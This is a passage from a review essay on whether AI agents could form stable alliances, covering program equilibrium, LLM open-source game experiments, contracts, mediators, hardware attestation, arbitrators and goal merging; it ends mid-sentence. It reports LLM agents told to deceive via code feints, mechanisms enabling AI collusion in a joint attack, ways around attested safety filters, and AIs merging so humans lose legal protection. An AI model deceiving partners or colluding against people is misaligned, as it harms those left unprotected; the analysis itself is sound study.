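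The same logic can produce defection, even where intuition suggests cooperation. FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its partner will cooperate. Critch and colleagues compare it with a more generous program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. This program never exploits anybody, yet two copies of it defect on each other. A proof that they both defect would make them both defect, so Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, and both programs find it.

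The outcome also depends on how long a proof the generous program can check. If the limit is ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof that its partner will defect is longer than that. If the limit is a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. The higher limit protects it from programs that always defect, but also stops it from cooperating with programs of its own kind.

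Critch and colleagues think that the same could happen to human institutions. Two organisations may cooperate mainly because they do not understand each other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they then become transparent to each other, each may find enough evidence to expect the other to defect, and may defect for that reason. They recommend that institutions first adopt a rule like FairBot's, which is to cooperate once they know that the other side will. Two institutions with such a rule could then inspect each other and sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement would not be binding, but their own rules would lead them to cooperate once they had signed it.

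Vague commitments are common among states, and some alliances probably last because neither side looks too closely at what the other would do. If AI agents had learned the same habits, letting them read each other's source code might break alliances that secrecy had preserved.

The theory also has basic gaps. Critch and colleagues could not determine what happens when the suspicious program meets the generous one. They conjectured that the suspicious one defects and the generous one cooperates, and listed this among ten open problems. If designers cannot work out how two programs will act when they meet, it makes little sense to assume that they will choose the best programs to submit.

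### Simulating the other player

A player might prefer to run the other player's program. The obvious way to do this is to write a program that simulates how the other would respond to it, then copies that response. But if both players do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever stops.

*Robust program equilibrium* (2018), by Oesterheld, fixes this with randomness. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program acts against it and does the same. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move. Here the earlier rounds are only simulated, so the players still play just once.

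When two of these programs meet, A usually simulates B, which usually simulates A, and so on down a chain. Each run has probability ε of cooperating without simulating the other program, which ends the chain. The chain therefore has 1/ε runs on average, counting the first, or 20 runs if ε is 0.05. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the one it simulated, so both players always cooperate and get 2 each.

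Now suppose that B hands in a program that always defects. A's program cooperates outright with probability ε, and B then gets 3. Otherwise A's program simulates B, sees a defection and defects as well, and B gets 1. On average B earns

3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

If ε is below one half, this is less than the 2 that B would get by cooperating. For example, when ε is 0.05, B earns only 1.1 by defecting.

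A cleverer program might try to defect only some of the time. Say that B's program cooperates with probability *q*. In this game, a player's average payoff is 1, minus its own probability of cooperating, plus twice the other player's. A's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, so B earns

1 − *q* + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*q*.

If ε is below one half, this rises with *q* and reaches its maximum of 2 when B always cooperates. No program can do better against the simulator, so two simulators form a program equilibrium.

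Against a program that always defects, A earns 1 − ε, slightly less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain. At ε = 0.01 the loss is negligible, but an encounter between two simulators takes 100 runs on average. Filan considers that wasteful, since nearly all the runs only continue the chain until it ends. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a program could recognise the pattern and skip to the result.

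The main advantage of simulation is that a program can run its partner without understanding it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find, whereas running one is easy. Simulation only helps, however, if the partner acts the same way in a simulation as it would in a real interaction.

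### Which designs survive small differences in code

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, found that the main designs all cooperate with each other, except for the copy-matching program. If every design cooperated only with itself, readable code would divide agents into camps according to who built them.

| Design | Reworded version of itself | Each other |
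|---|---|---|
| Cooperates only with an exact copy | Defects | Defects on both other designs |
| Cooperates if it can prove the other will | Cooperates | Cooperates with the simulator |
| Simulates the other and copies it | Cooperates | Cooperates with the proof-based program |

The argument for FairBot and the simulator also uses Löb's theorem. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the simulator will cooperate, and the simulator cooperates if its simulation shows FairBot cooperating. A proof that the simulator cooperates would therefore lead FairBot, and then the simulator, to cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

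An opportunist would fault both designs for cooperating with programs that would have cooperated anyway. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore exploits unconditional cooperators but cooperates with FairBot and with itself. To cooperate with Oesterheld's simulator, PrudentBot has to relax the second requirement slightly, because the simulator cooperates unconditionally a small fraction ε of the time. If ε is 0.05, PrudentBot must accept a partner that defects against the constant defector only 95% of the time.

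PrudentBot's extra test has some value in an alliance. A member that helps everyone unconditionally also helps traitors, and being exploited gives it a reason to become more selective. But a program with more conditions is harder for others to analyse, and a partner that cannot finish its analysis in time will probably defect. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, argues more generally that any agent that must judge its partner with limited computing power may fail to recognise a partner that is willing to cooperate, whatever method it uses. Agents that want allies therefore have a reason to keep their code simple.

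### Many stable bargains, good and bad

Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result, known as a folk theorem after a similar one about repeated games. Each player has a minimum payoff, which is the lowest the other players can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, since a player can always defect. The theorem is that any combination of payoffs results from some program equilibrium if the players could produce it by their independent choices and it gives each player at least this minimum.

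The program that achieves this extends the copy-matcher with a list of what each player should do and a list of punishments. If all the texts match, each player carries out its part of the plan. If one player's text differs, the others use the punishment that holds that player to its minimum. Each player knows its own task and what the others will do if it shirks, as in an alliance with a written plan.

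The theorem covers mutual cooperation but also many worse outcomes, including mutual defection. In the interview, Oesterheld gives the example of a deal in which one player always cooperates and the other does so only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the player who always cooperates gets 1.2 on average and the other gets 2.4. The player who always cooperates has no reason to leave, because it would get only 1 without the deal. The deal stays stable until the other player cooperates only half of the time, when the player who always cooperates no longer gains anything from it.

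Readable code therefore enforces whatever bargain the agents reach, but the agents still have to agree on one. If A submits a program built around a 60% contribution and B submits one built around full contributions from both, the texts do not match. Both programs then punish, and the players get 1 each although both wanted a deal. NATO members' quarrels over defence spending are also about who contributes how much, and reading their allies' source code would not have settled them. An expansionist agent could use the same tools to hold weaker partners to a bargain that is barely better for them than fighting.

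The copy-matching programs behind this theorem are fragile, so Cooper and colleagues asked whether simulation could achieve the same range of outcomes. Oesterheld's original simulator cannot, because it can start only about one simulation per run. If each run started two, the simulations would multiply faster than they ended. The simulator therefore observes only one move by one partner, so it cannot punish a betrayal from several simulated rounds earlier, and in a group of three or more it may not be able to identify who defected first.

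Their solution is to give every program the same list of random numbers. If the first number on the list is below ε, a program makes its opening move without simulating anyone. Otherwise it crosses the number off and simulates all the players, including itself, using the rest of the list. Because every simulation reads the same list, they all end at the same entry, however many simulations there are. The program can then read a whole simulated history and respond to any part of it. The simulations still multiply at each level, but most are duplicates, so a program that stores its results can avoid repeating them.

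With this shared list, simulating programs can sustain every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than its minimum. Cooper and colleagues proved that without it, no simulation-based program can achieve everything in Tennenholtz's theorem. In practice, the agents would need a source of random numbers that all of them could see and none could influence. Oesterheld describes a central party that hands out the numbers. That is a much smaller job than enforcing a treaty, but the most flexible of these alliances would still rely on someone outside them.

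### From short programs to neural networks

These designs are short programs with explicit rules, whereas the behaviour of today's AI agents depends mostly on the parameters of a neural network, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts bit by bit. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, adapted the theory to agents of this kind. In their simplest model each player has a single parameter, θ, and A cooperates with probability

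σ(θ<sub>A</sub> + γθ<sub>B</sub>),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero. The coupling, γ, measures how strongly A's behaviour responds to B's parameter. If γ is zero, the players ignore each other's internals and the game is an ordinary one. Each player learns selfishly, by repeatedly moving its own parameter a small step in whichever direction raises its own payoff.

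In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1, and the other's cooperation is worth 2 to it. Suppose both parameters start at zero and A raises its own a little. A's probability of cooperating rises slightly, and B's rises by γ times as much. A gains if 2γ is greater than 1, so selfish learning moves toward cooperation when γ is above one half and toward defection when it is below. For any symmetric game with two moves of the usual kind, Todorov and colleagues give the threshold as

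γ* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*) / (*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*),

where *R* is the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting on a cooperator and *S* for cooperating with a defector.

The first section's alliance example, in which only doubt kept the two states from resisting together, has *R* = 8, *S* = 0 and *T* = *P* = 5, so the threshold is 2/8, or 0.25. Agents that start equally likely to resist or stay out would drift toward staying out if they could not read each other, but a fairly weak coupling would reverse this. Overcoming free-riding takes a stronger coupling than overcoming doubt.

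The threshold describes only the first steps of learning, not whether the players have any reason to leave the point they finally reach. Todorov and colleagues found cases with weaker coupling in which they do. The players also do not choose γ in this simple model, so it shows what responsive agents would learn but not why anyone would build them to be responsive.

A second version partly answers this. It adds a small neural network and lets training adjust the coupling along with everything else. The agents learned to cooperate when Todorov and colleagues started the coupling at 1.5, well above the threshold, but not reliably when they started it at zero, even though the network could represent cooperation. So designers would probably have to build in the responsiveness from the start. The models also cover only two players who meet once and can each see all of the other's parameters.

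### What language models do with each other's code

Language models can now read and write programs, so researchers can test some of this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first measured how well twelve models predict what a program will do. They showed the models 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. They ran the programs to find the right answers.

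To check that the models were following the logic rather than picking up hints from the wording, they repeated the test on altered code. In one version they removed the comments and replaced the programs' class names, which often reveal the strategy. In another they also replaced every other name in the code with a meaningless string. The table gives some of the results, all from models that reasoned step by step before answering, either by default or because they were prompted to.

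| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Scrambling the names lowered the best models' scores by only a few percentage points, but the smallest model's score fell by nearly ten. Reasoning before answering made a far larger difference. Without reasoning, Mistral Small scored 40.2% on the original code, about half its score with reasoning. Programs that involve chance were significantly harder to predict than deterministic ones.

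These scores compare well with the record of states. If half of the programs were cooperative and the errors fell evenly, a program that o4-mini classified as cooperative would be cooperative about 84% of the time, even with scrambled names. States have kept about two-thirds of the alliance promises that were tested by war. But the comparison makes the models look better than they should, because scrambling names makes code harder to read without changing what it does, and the people who wrote these strategies were not trying to disguise a betrayal. Some of the strategies are also famous enough that they may have been in the models' training data. However, the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are more likely to understate than to overstate what agents can do now.

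In a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. In each stage, both agents saw the program the other had used in the previous stage, then wrote a program that played ten rounds. Some agents were told only to maximise their own score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. Taking a coin of one's own colour gains a point, and taking one of the other player's colour makes the other player lose two points.

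The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents, even though they tried to exploit their partners most often and were the only ones to make much use of feints, meaning code that appeared to be written mainly to mislead. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to the other two groups, partly because they wrote a lot of code to defend themselves. Every group scored best when its partner was a cooperative agent.

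The experiment gives less support to program equilibrium itself. The programs analysed their opponents' code much less after the first stage. The agents continued to adapt to each other, but mainly by studying how earlier stages had gone. In the prisoner's dilemma, they discovered that simple variants of tit for tat were hard to beat and dropped the code-reading parts of their programs. Tit for tat works because the game repeats, and it does not require players to read each other's code. This cooperation is therefore little evidence that agents would stand by each other in a single encounter with an aggressor, where readable code was supposed to give them a great advantage over states.

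Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the scores to simulate evolution. They started with equal numbers of the three groups and let those with above-average scores grow at the expense of the rest. In the Coin Game, the agents that cared only about their own score drove both the cooperative and the deceptive ones to extinction. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable. As the folk theorem suggests, the agents' ability to read each other's code did not determine which of these populations emerged.

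## The view that contracts, mediators and secure hardware could bind AI allies

Companies that know little about each other's workings can still trade because courts enforce their contracts. AI agents that cannot inspect each other's workings might form alliances in the same way, if something outside them made betrayal unprofitable or impossible. They would then only need to understand the enforcer, which could be much simpler than a neural network.

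States have no outside enforcer to hold them to their alliances. Anni Leskelä argues in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that AI agents able to bind themselves more firmly than states can might avoid many of the failures of human diplomacy, but their threats could also become more credible.

### Making betrayal cost more than it gains

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. A contract can remove this gain by moving payments according to how each player acts. Suppose both players hand a deposit of 1.5 to a third party, which returns it only to a player that cooperates. The payoffs become:

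| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Each player now gets 0.5 more by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any forfeit *F* larger than 1 makes cooperation the better choice, because a defector gets 3 − *F* against a cooperator and 1 − *F* against another defector, while a cooperator gets 2 and 0. With the deposits in place, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium, whereas with readable code mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

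The players still have to sign. If the contract takes effect only when both do, an agent that expects its partner to refuse gains nothing by signing, so both refusing is also stable. The forfeit must be larger if the third party might miss a betrayal. If it catches only half of them, the forfeit must exceed 2.

Who receives the forfeit also matters. A forfeit of 3 paid to the deserted ally would protect that ally as well as strong defences did in the first section's alliance example, and would give its partner a reason to stay.

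A third party can sometimes change behaviour by promising a payment it never has to make. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* describes a mediator whose only power is that others trust it to pay what it has promised. Suppose such a mediator promises 6 to any state that resists the aggressor alone. A state that resists then gets 8 if its ally joins in and 6 if it does not, compared with 5 for staying out. Both states therefore resist, so the mediator pays nothing.

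This works for free because mutual resistance was already an equilibrium in that example, and only doubt prevented it. Tennenholtz reports that a mediator can bring about an outcome for free exactly when it is already a Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not, so the mediator would have to pay each player at least 1 every time. A trusted guarantor can therefore remove doubt about an ally cheaply, but it has to spend money or collect fines to stop free-riding.

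Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, apply the same idea to the people who choose which AI agents to deploy. They think it suits commercial platforms that already charge for their services, but point out that decentralised settings often have no authority that could impose or enforce the payments.

### Letting a mediator act for both sides

Tennenholtz and Dov Monderer also proposed a mediator that needs no money. It publishes a rule, and each player can either let the mediator move for it or choose its own move. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player that delegates alone. This produces the same payoffs as the previous section's program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so delegating is never worse than defecting. But the players only have to read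 the mediator's rule, instead of reading each other's code and writing identical programs.

The mediator needs control over the players' moves. If an ally could recall its forces when the fighting started, delegating them would bind it no more than a promise would. States with an integrated command keep the right to recall their troops. An AI agent could perhaps give up that right, for instance by handing over the only key to a weapon or a computing cluster.

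In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) study a broader class of devices that act for a player and respond to the device the other player has chosen. In one example, two divorcing spouses each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer but is aggressive toward everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never the worse choice, and if both spouses do so, they settle amicably. Kalai and colleagues prove a folk theorem for such devices in two-player games. Unlike Tennenholtz's theorem for programs, it also covers payoffs that the players could reach only by coordinating their choices.

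Kalai and colleagues also show how conditional promises can go wrong. If two shops both advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. If two players each commit to doing whatever the other does, both cooperating and both defecting are consistent with their promises. Similarly, if two allies each pledged to fight if the other fought, they could both fight or both stay out without breaking their pledges. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by making each device respond to the other side's published rule instead of its eventual action. They describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not suit real life.

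A mediator also needs a suitable goal. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a mediator that maximised the players' total payoff in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the highest total came from sacrificing the second player. That player learned to defect, and the game ended in mutual defection, just as it did without a mediator. A mediator that had to give each player a reason to delegate to it did much better, although it could not reach the highest total. A joint commander willing to give up one member's territory to win the war would probably have the same trouble keeping that member in the alliance.

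Larger groups are harder to hold together because several members may leave at once. Tennenholtz reports that in games where all players have the same options and payoffs, a mediator can make the best outcome safe against any group of up to *k* deserters if the number of players is divisible by *k*! (*k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1). This result covers groups of up to three deserters in an alliance of six, but does not guarantee protection against even two in an alliance of seven.

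### Holding the deposit on a shared ledger

A deposit is only as safe as whoever holds it. One possible holder is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that none of them can rewrite it alone. Programs stored on the ledger, usually called smart contracts, can hold money and release it under fixed conditions. In principle, two agents could put their deposits in a smart contract without trusting each other or a bank.

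The program can apply its rule only to events it has information about. It can easily confirm that an agent made a payment. But it would need outside reports to establish whether an ally defended a data centre or sent drones to the front, and a traitor would have strong reason to falsify them. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) notes that participants in such systems often misreport what they know to gain an advantage.

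Sun and colleagues also describe how a ledger's operators can exploit its users. The operator who orders transactions can often see what others plan to do, insert a transaction just before or after theirs, and take part of the profit. A mediator that certifies how an agent works could also accept a bribe to certify something false, and a single victim might be unable to prove it. Most of the team worked for blockchain organisations, which makes their account of these weaknesses more convincing.

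Sun and colleagues distinguish between proving that an agent kept its commitment and watching for violations to punish. In 2023, cryptographic proofs could cover neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but they made the networks 10 to 20 times slower. Most real systems therefore relied on monitoring and penalties. Sun and colleagues argue that this approach falls short if a violation occasionally brings an enormous gain, and they mention one such exploit that caused a $20 million loss.

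### Proving which program is running

Attestation is cryptographic evidence from hardware that a particular program is running on it. The evidence comes from a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. The theory of readable code assumes that the program an agent shows its partner is the one it runs, and attestation could provide evidence of this.

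Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used an enclave to prove that an AI agent's replies had gone through a particular safety filter. Their method has four steps:

1. The agent's owner loads a public program, which contains the filter, into the enclave. The enclave computes the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the program.
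2. The program takes in the owner's private agent, runs it and applies the filter.
3. For each reply, the enclave issues a document with the program's fingerprint and a fingerprint of the request and reply. It signs this document with a key that the owner cannot reach.
4. The user checks that the signature leads back to the hardware maker or cloud company, and that both fingerprints match the public program and the messages.

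Jin and colleagues tested the system by editing the filter 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the reply 100 times. The user's check caught every change. The enclave made replies about a third slower, and renting the server cost 18.5 times as much, though still only about 19 cents an hour.

Allies could use the same method to keep most of their secrets. An agent could hide its strategy while proving that all its orders went through a public program that blocked attacks on its partner. The enclave can issue new evidence with every message, so the partner would notice if the owner replaced the program after signing the treaty, if only because the evidence would stop arriving. Governments have no comparable way to show that a new foreign minister is bound by the old one's promises.

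Jin and colleagues caution that proving a filter ran does not prove safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters they used, caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test. The filter also has to be public for the proof to work, so a malicious owner can search for ways around it. A program that blocked attacks on allies would have the same weakness, and an opponent would have far more to gain from getting around it.

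Attestation can cover more than a filter. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that attests to the agent's code, its language model and the user's inputs. A partner would then know which model the agent runs on, but would still have to predict what the agent would do in a war. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) similarly argues that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough to govern it. The owner could also run a second agent on ordinary hardware and use it to betray the partner.

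The strength of the evidence also depends on the enclave's design and on trust in the vendor's attestation system, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). *AI Identity* (2026) describes a protocol, CrossGuard, that lets enclaves on Intel and AMD chips verify each other and keeps the records on a shared ledger. The two sides then don't have to rely on a single vendor, but each still has to trust the maker of the other's chips. An aggressor that controlled that company could presumably forge the evidence.

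### An arbitrator that the agents build together

Leskelä doubts that advanced AI systems will be able to read each other well, since training may leave them as opaque as human brains. But a system with far more computing power than any of them might be able to judge whether they mean what they promise. This arbitrator would probably have no goals of its own. She suggests that agents of similar ability could build it together, watching each other so that none could secretly bias the result.

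In this version it would check commitments without punishing anyone who broke them. Agents that would never accept a common ruler might accept a common inspector. The arrangement might also favour promises over threats. An agent that wants to prove its threat is genuine needs the victim to take part in the inspection, and the victim can simply refuse. (Simple automatic devices work well for threats, as Leskelä notes. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a system that could launch nuclear retaliation with very little human involvement.)

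Leskelä is unsure how much more capable the arbitrator would have to be. Humans have about 86 billion neurons and the roundworm *C. elegans* has 302, yet after years of work researchers still cannot explain most of the worm's behaviour from its wiring. The arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on indirect evidence, such as an agent's history and small inconsistencies in its conduct, which a clever agent would try to hide.

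Leskelä's other main doubt is whether the agents would keep funding the arbitrator. It would have to keep growing to stay ahead of the agents it inspected, and they would have to fund it from what they gained by cooperating. If it required more than they gained, they would stop contributing. She suggests that they might need it only during an unstable early period, until they had made their most valuable agreements.

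Agents facing conquest could justify spending a great deal on an arbitrator, so cost seems a smaller obstacle to a defensive alliance than to ordinary trade. Time could be a bigger obstacle, because the agents would have to finish building the arbitrator before the attack. They would also need to keep using it, since an agent's intentions could change after it signed.

An easier alternative is to use existing trust. If A and B share many components and B and C have a long history together, A and C could verify their agreements through B. Leskelä considers this only a rough sketch. In an alliance, this arrangement would also give B a great deal of power to deceive the other two.

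### What language models do when an enforcer exists

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the first experiment to compare several of these arrangements using the same AI agents. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. They told each model to maximise its own points and paired it with every other model and with itself. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

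The models played four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off:

- The prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used here.
- A trust game, in which one player decides how much to invest with another, who can keep all the returns.
- The traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price and both are tempted to undercut the other slightly.
- A public goods game, in which three players can each pay into a common fund that benefits all of them equally.

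Tewolde and colleagues first ran each game once, with nothing to enforce cooperation. They then tried four mechanisms. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, partners changed every round, but players could see each other's records. For mediation, every model proposed a rule for the mediator, and for contracts, a schedule of payments. The players then voted, and the game used the winning proposal. In theory, each mechanism can sustain full cooperation among rational players.

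The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are calculated from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report, using their scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
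| None | 10% | 9% | 6% | 3% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 89% | 36% | 33% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 67% | 4% | 17% | 32% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 36% | 43% | 2% | 10% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 81% | 67% | 47% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 78% | 71% | 88% | 80% |

Without a mechanism, all the newer models defected almost every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes AI agents will be loyal allies by temperament, but it makes the effect of contracts and mediation more impressive. Under these mechanisms, the models usually said they cooperated because it best served their own interests.

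Repetition worked much less well when partners changed. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, and giving them more history made things worse. Leskelä argues that a good record is also unreliable when stakes rise over time, because an agent that plans to betray its partners later will behave honestly while the stakes are low. The fewer rivals it expects to survive the next conflict, the less it needs their trust.

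The public goods game is the closest to an alliance with several members, because each player can leave the contributing to the other two. Contracts kept most of their effect in this game, but mediation and repetition lost much of theirs. This is partly because the weaker models often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. Across all four games, GPT-4o scored only 24% under mediation, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored at least 85%. Newer agents would probably do better than the averages in the table.

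Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that scored best for themselves. Cooperation rose to 99% or more under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell from 7% to 2% without a mechanism to reward it.

The ranking was different in a stag hunt, run as a separate check. The models averaged 3.7 out of 5 points without a mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediation, 4.8 with repetition and 4.9 or more with reputation. GPT-4o and Qwen still did poorly with contracts, perhaps because the contracts confused them. So for allies that risk being abandoned but have no incentive to free-ride, a visible record may help more than an elaborate contract.

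The experiment is limited as evidence about alliances because the game itself made the payments and applied the mediator's rule. No agent could refuse to pay, bribe the mediator or seize the deposits. The experiment shows that language models can design and use a reliable enforcer, but in a real alliance they would still need to find one. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that the same mechanisms could help agents collude against others. For example, an expansionist agent could use a contract to hold its accomplices to a joint attack.

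### When betrayal could win everything

States have tried similar devices for centuries. Medieval rulers often gave hostages as security for a treaty or a debt. After the Treaty of Brétigny in 1360, England held several French nobles, including King John II's son Louis of Anjou, as security for the king's ransom. Louis fled in 1363. Few rulers have been so scrupulous, but John felt bound to return to captivity in London, where he died the next year.

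Like a deposit, a hostage deters betrayal only if the party that gives it values it more than what it would gain by betraying its ally. A copy of an AI agent would make a poor hostage, because the original would lose little if its ally deleted the copy. Computing hardware or money would be better. But an agent can never pledge more than it has, and if betraying its ally would let it take over everything its rivals own, no deposit would be large enough. The betrayed ally also might not survive to collect the deposit, and agents cannot use the resources they have deposited for defence.

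Escrow, in which a neutral party holds property until both sides have done their part, has worked among states in narrower disputes. In January 1981, an account controlled by Algeria's central bank held about $8 billion of Iranian assets until Algeria confirmed that the American hostages had left Iran. Iran and the United States both trusted Algeria, the hostages' departure was easy to verify, and neither country's survival was at stake. When an ally is attacked, at least the last of these conditions is unlikely to hold.

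Guarantor powers are the closest thing states have had to an outside enforcer of alliances. In 1839, five great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. One of them was Prussia, which later became the core of the German Empire, and in 1914 Germany invaded Belgium. Britain went to war to honour the guarantee but could not stop Germany from occupying most of the country. A guarantor has its own interests, and it may be too weak to help or may even be the aggressor.

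An arbitrator without goals of its own would avoid the conflict of interest, but somebody would still control its hardware and power supply. An expansionist agent would have good reason to attack the arbitrator first, or take over the ledger or the chip maker. The agents could make the arbitrator strong enough to defend itself and punish anyone who broke an agreement. But Leskelä points out that a world with such a central power would no longer really be one of independent rivals. If the arbitrator could defeat an aggressor by itself, the agents would hardly need an alliance, and they would have to worry about the arbitrator instead.

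Allies can rely on a smaller deposit if they divide their cooperation into small steps. Suppose a traitor could gain 20 from one large exchange of weapons or computing power. The deposit would then have to exceed 20. If the allies split the exchange into 20 equal steps and stop at the first betrayal, a traitor can gain only 1, so a deposit of 1.5 is enough. This could work well while they prepare for a war, but it would be much less useful once the war began, because an ally that has already committed its forces cannot always wait to see whether its partner will follow.

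## The view that AI agents could merge their goals instead of allying

Deposits and mediators leave each ally with its own goal, so each still has a reason to break the agreement if the gain becomes large enough. Two AI agents could go further and merge, replacing themselves with a single successor that pursues an agreed compromise between their goals. Once the successor holds everything the two agents owned, there is no separate ally left that could desert.

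The idea goes back at least to *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a mailing-list message by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money. Dai starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each keeps information to itself. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but the managers and employees still have interests of their own, and somebody has to supervise them for as long as the new company exists.

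Two AI agents could avoid the need for supervision by building a third agent whose only goal was the agreed compromise, then transferring all their information and property to it. They would have to check the new agent only once, while building it, which Dai thinks is much easier than proving what code an existing agent runs. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. Agents could also rewrite their own goals to match instead of building a successor, but they might need a trusted third party to confirm that everyone had done so, and there would be no third party once only two groups remained.

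Dai returned to the subject in a 2019 forum post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that humans could live comfortably among far more capable robots, provided the robots kept peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai replied that agents able to merge would need no laws among themselves, so humans could not count on such laws to protect them.

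### One goal from two

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so that the agent always prefers whichever option has the higher number on average. If A and B have the utility functions *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub>, their successor can maximise the weighted sum

*wU*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*)*U*<sub>B</sub>,

where the weight *w*, between 0 and 1, determines how much A's goal counts.

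In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, such a successor would choose both moves. With equal weights, mutual cooperation scores 2, having one player exploit the other scores 1.5, and mutual defection scores 1. The successor therefore cooperates on both sides, and there is no separate player left to free-ride. But if A's weight *w* is above two-thirds, the successor does best by defecting for A and cooperating for B, because 3*w* is then more than 2. B's goal would get 0, so B would do better to stay independent and defect, which would get it at least 1. The agents therefore have to negotiate the weights as carefully as states negotiate a treaty.

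The case for using a weighted sum comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) derive a version of the theorem for a machine that serves two parties. If the parties have the same beliefs, every efficient plan maximises a weighted sum of their utilities for some choice of weights. A plan is efficient if no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for the other.

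The proof is mostly geometry. Each plan can be drawn as a point on a graph, with A's average payoff on one axis and B's on the other. The machine can also choose between plans at random, so the available points fill a shape with no dents or holes. At any point on the outer edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. The theorem does not determine which point on the edge the parties should choose.

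### Dividing what a war would destroy

Suppose AI agents A and B dispute 100 units of computing power. A war would destroy 30 units and leave the winner with the other 70, and A would win with probability 0.7. A can therefore expect 0.7 × 70 = 49 units from war, and B can expect 0.3 × 70 = 21. Merging would save the 30 units that war would destroy. If they share these equally, each gets 15 more than it could expect from war, so 64 units go toward A's goal and 36 toward B's.

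Sharing the saving equally is only a convention. Any division that gives A between 49 and 79 units is at least as good as war for both sides, so they still have 30 units to bargain over if they merge.

The weights alone cannot produce the 64/36 split. Say that each agent's utility is simply the number of units devoted to its goal, which makes it linear. If A's goal gets *x* units, the successor's score is

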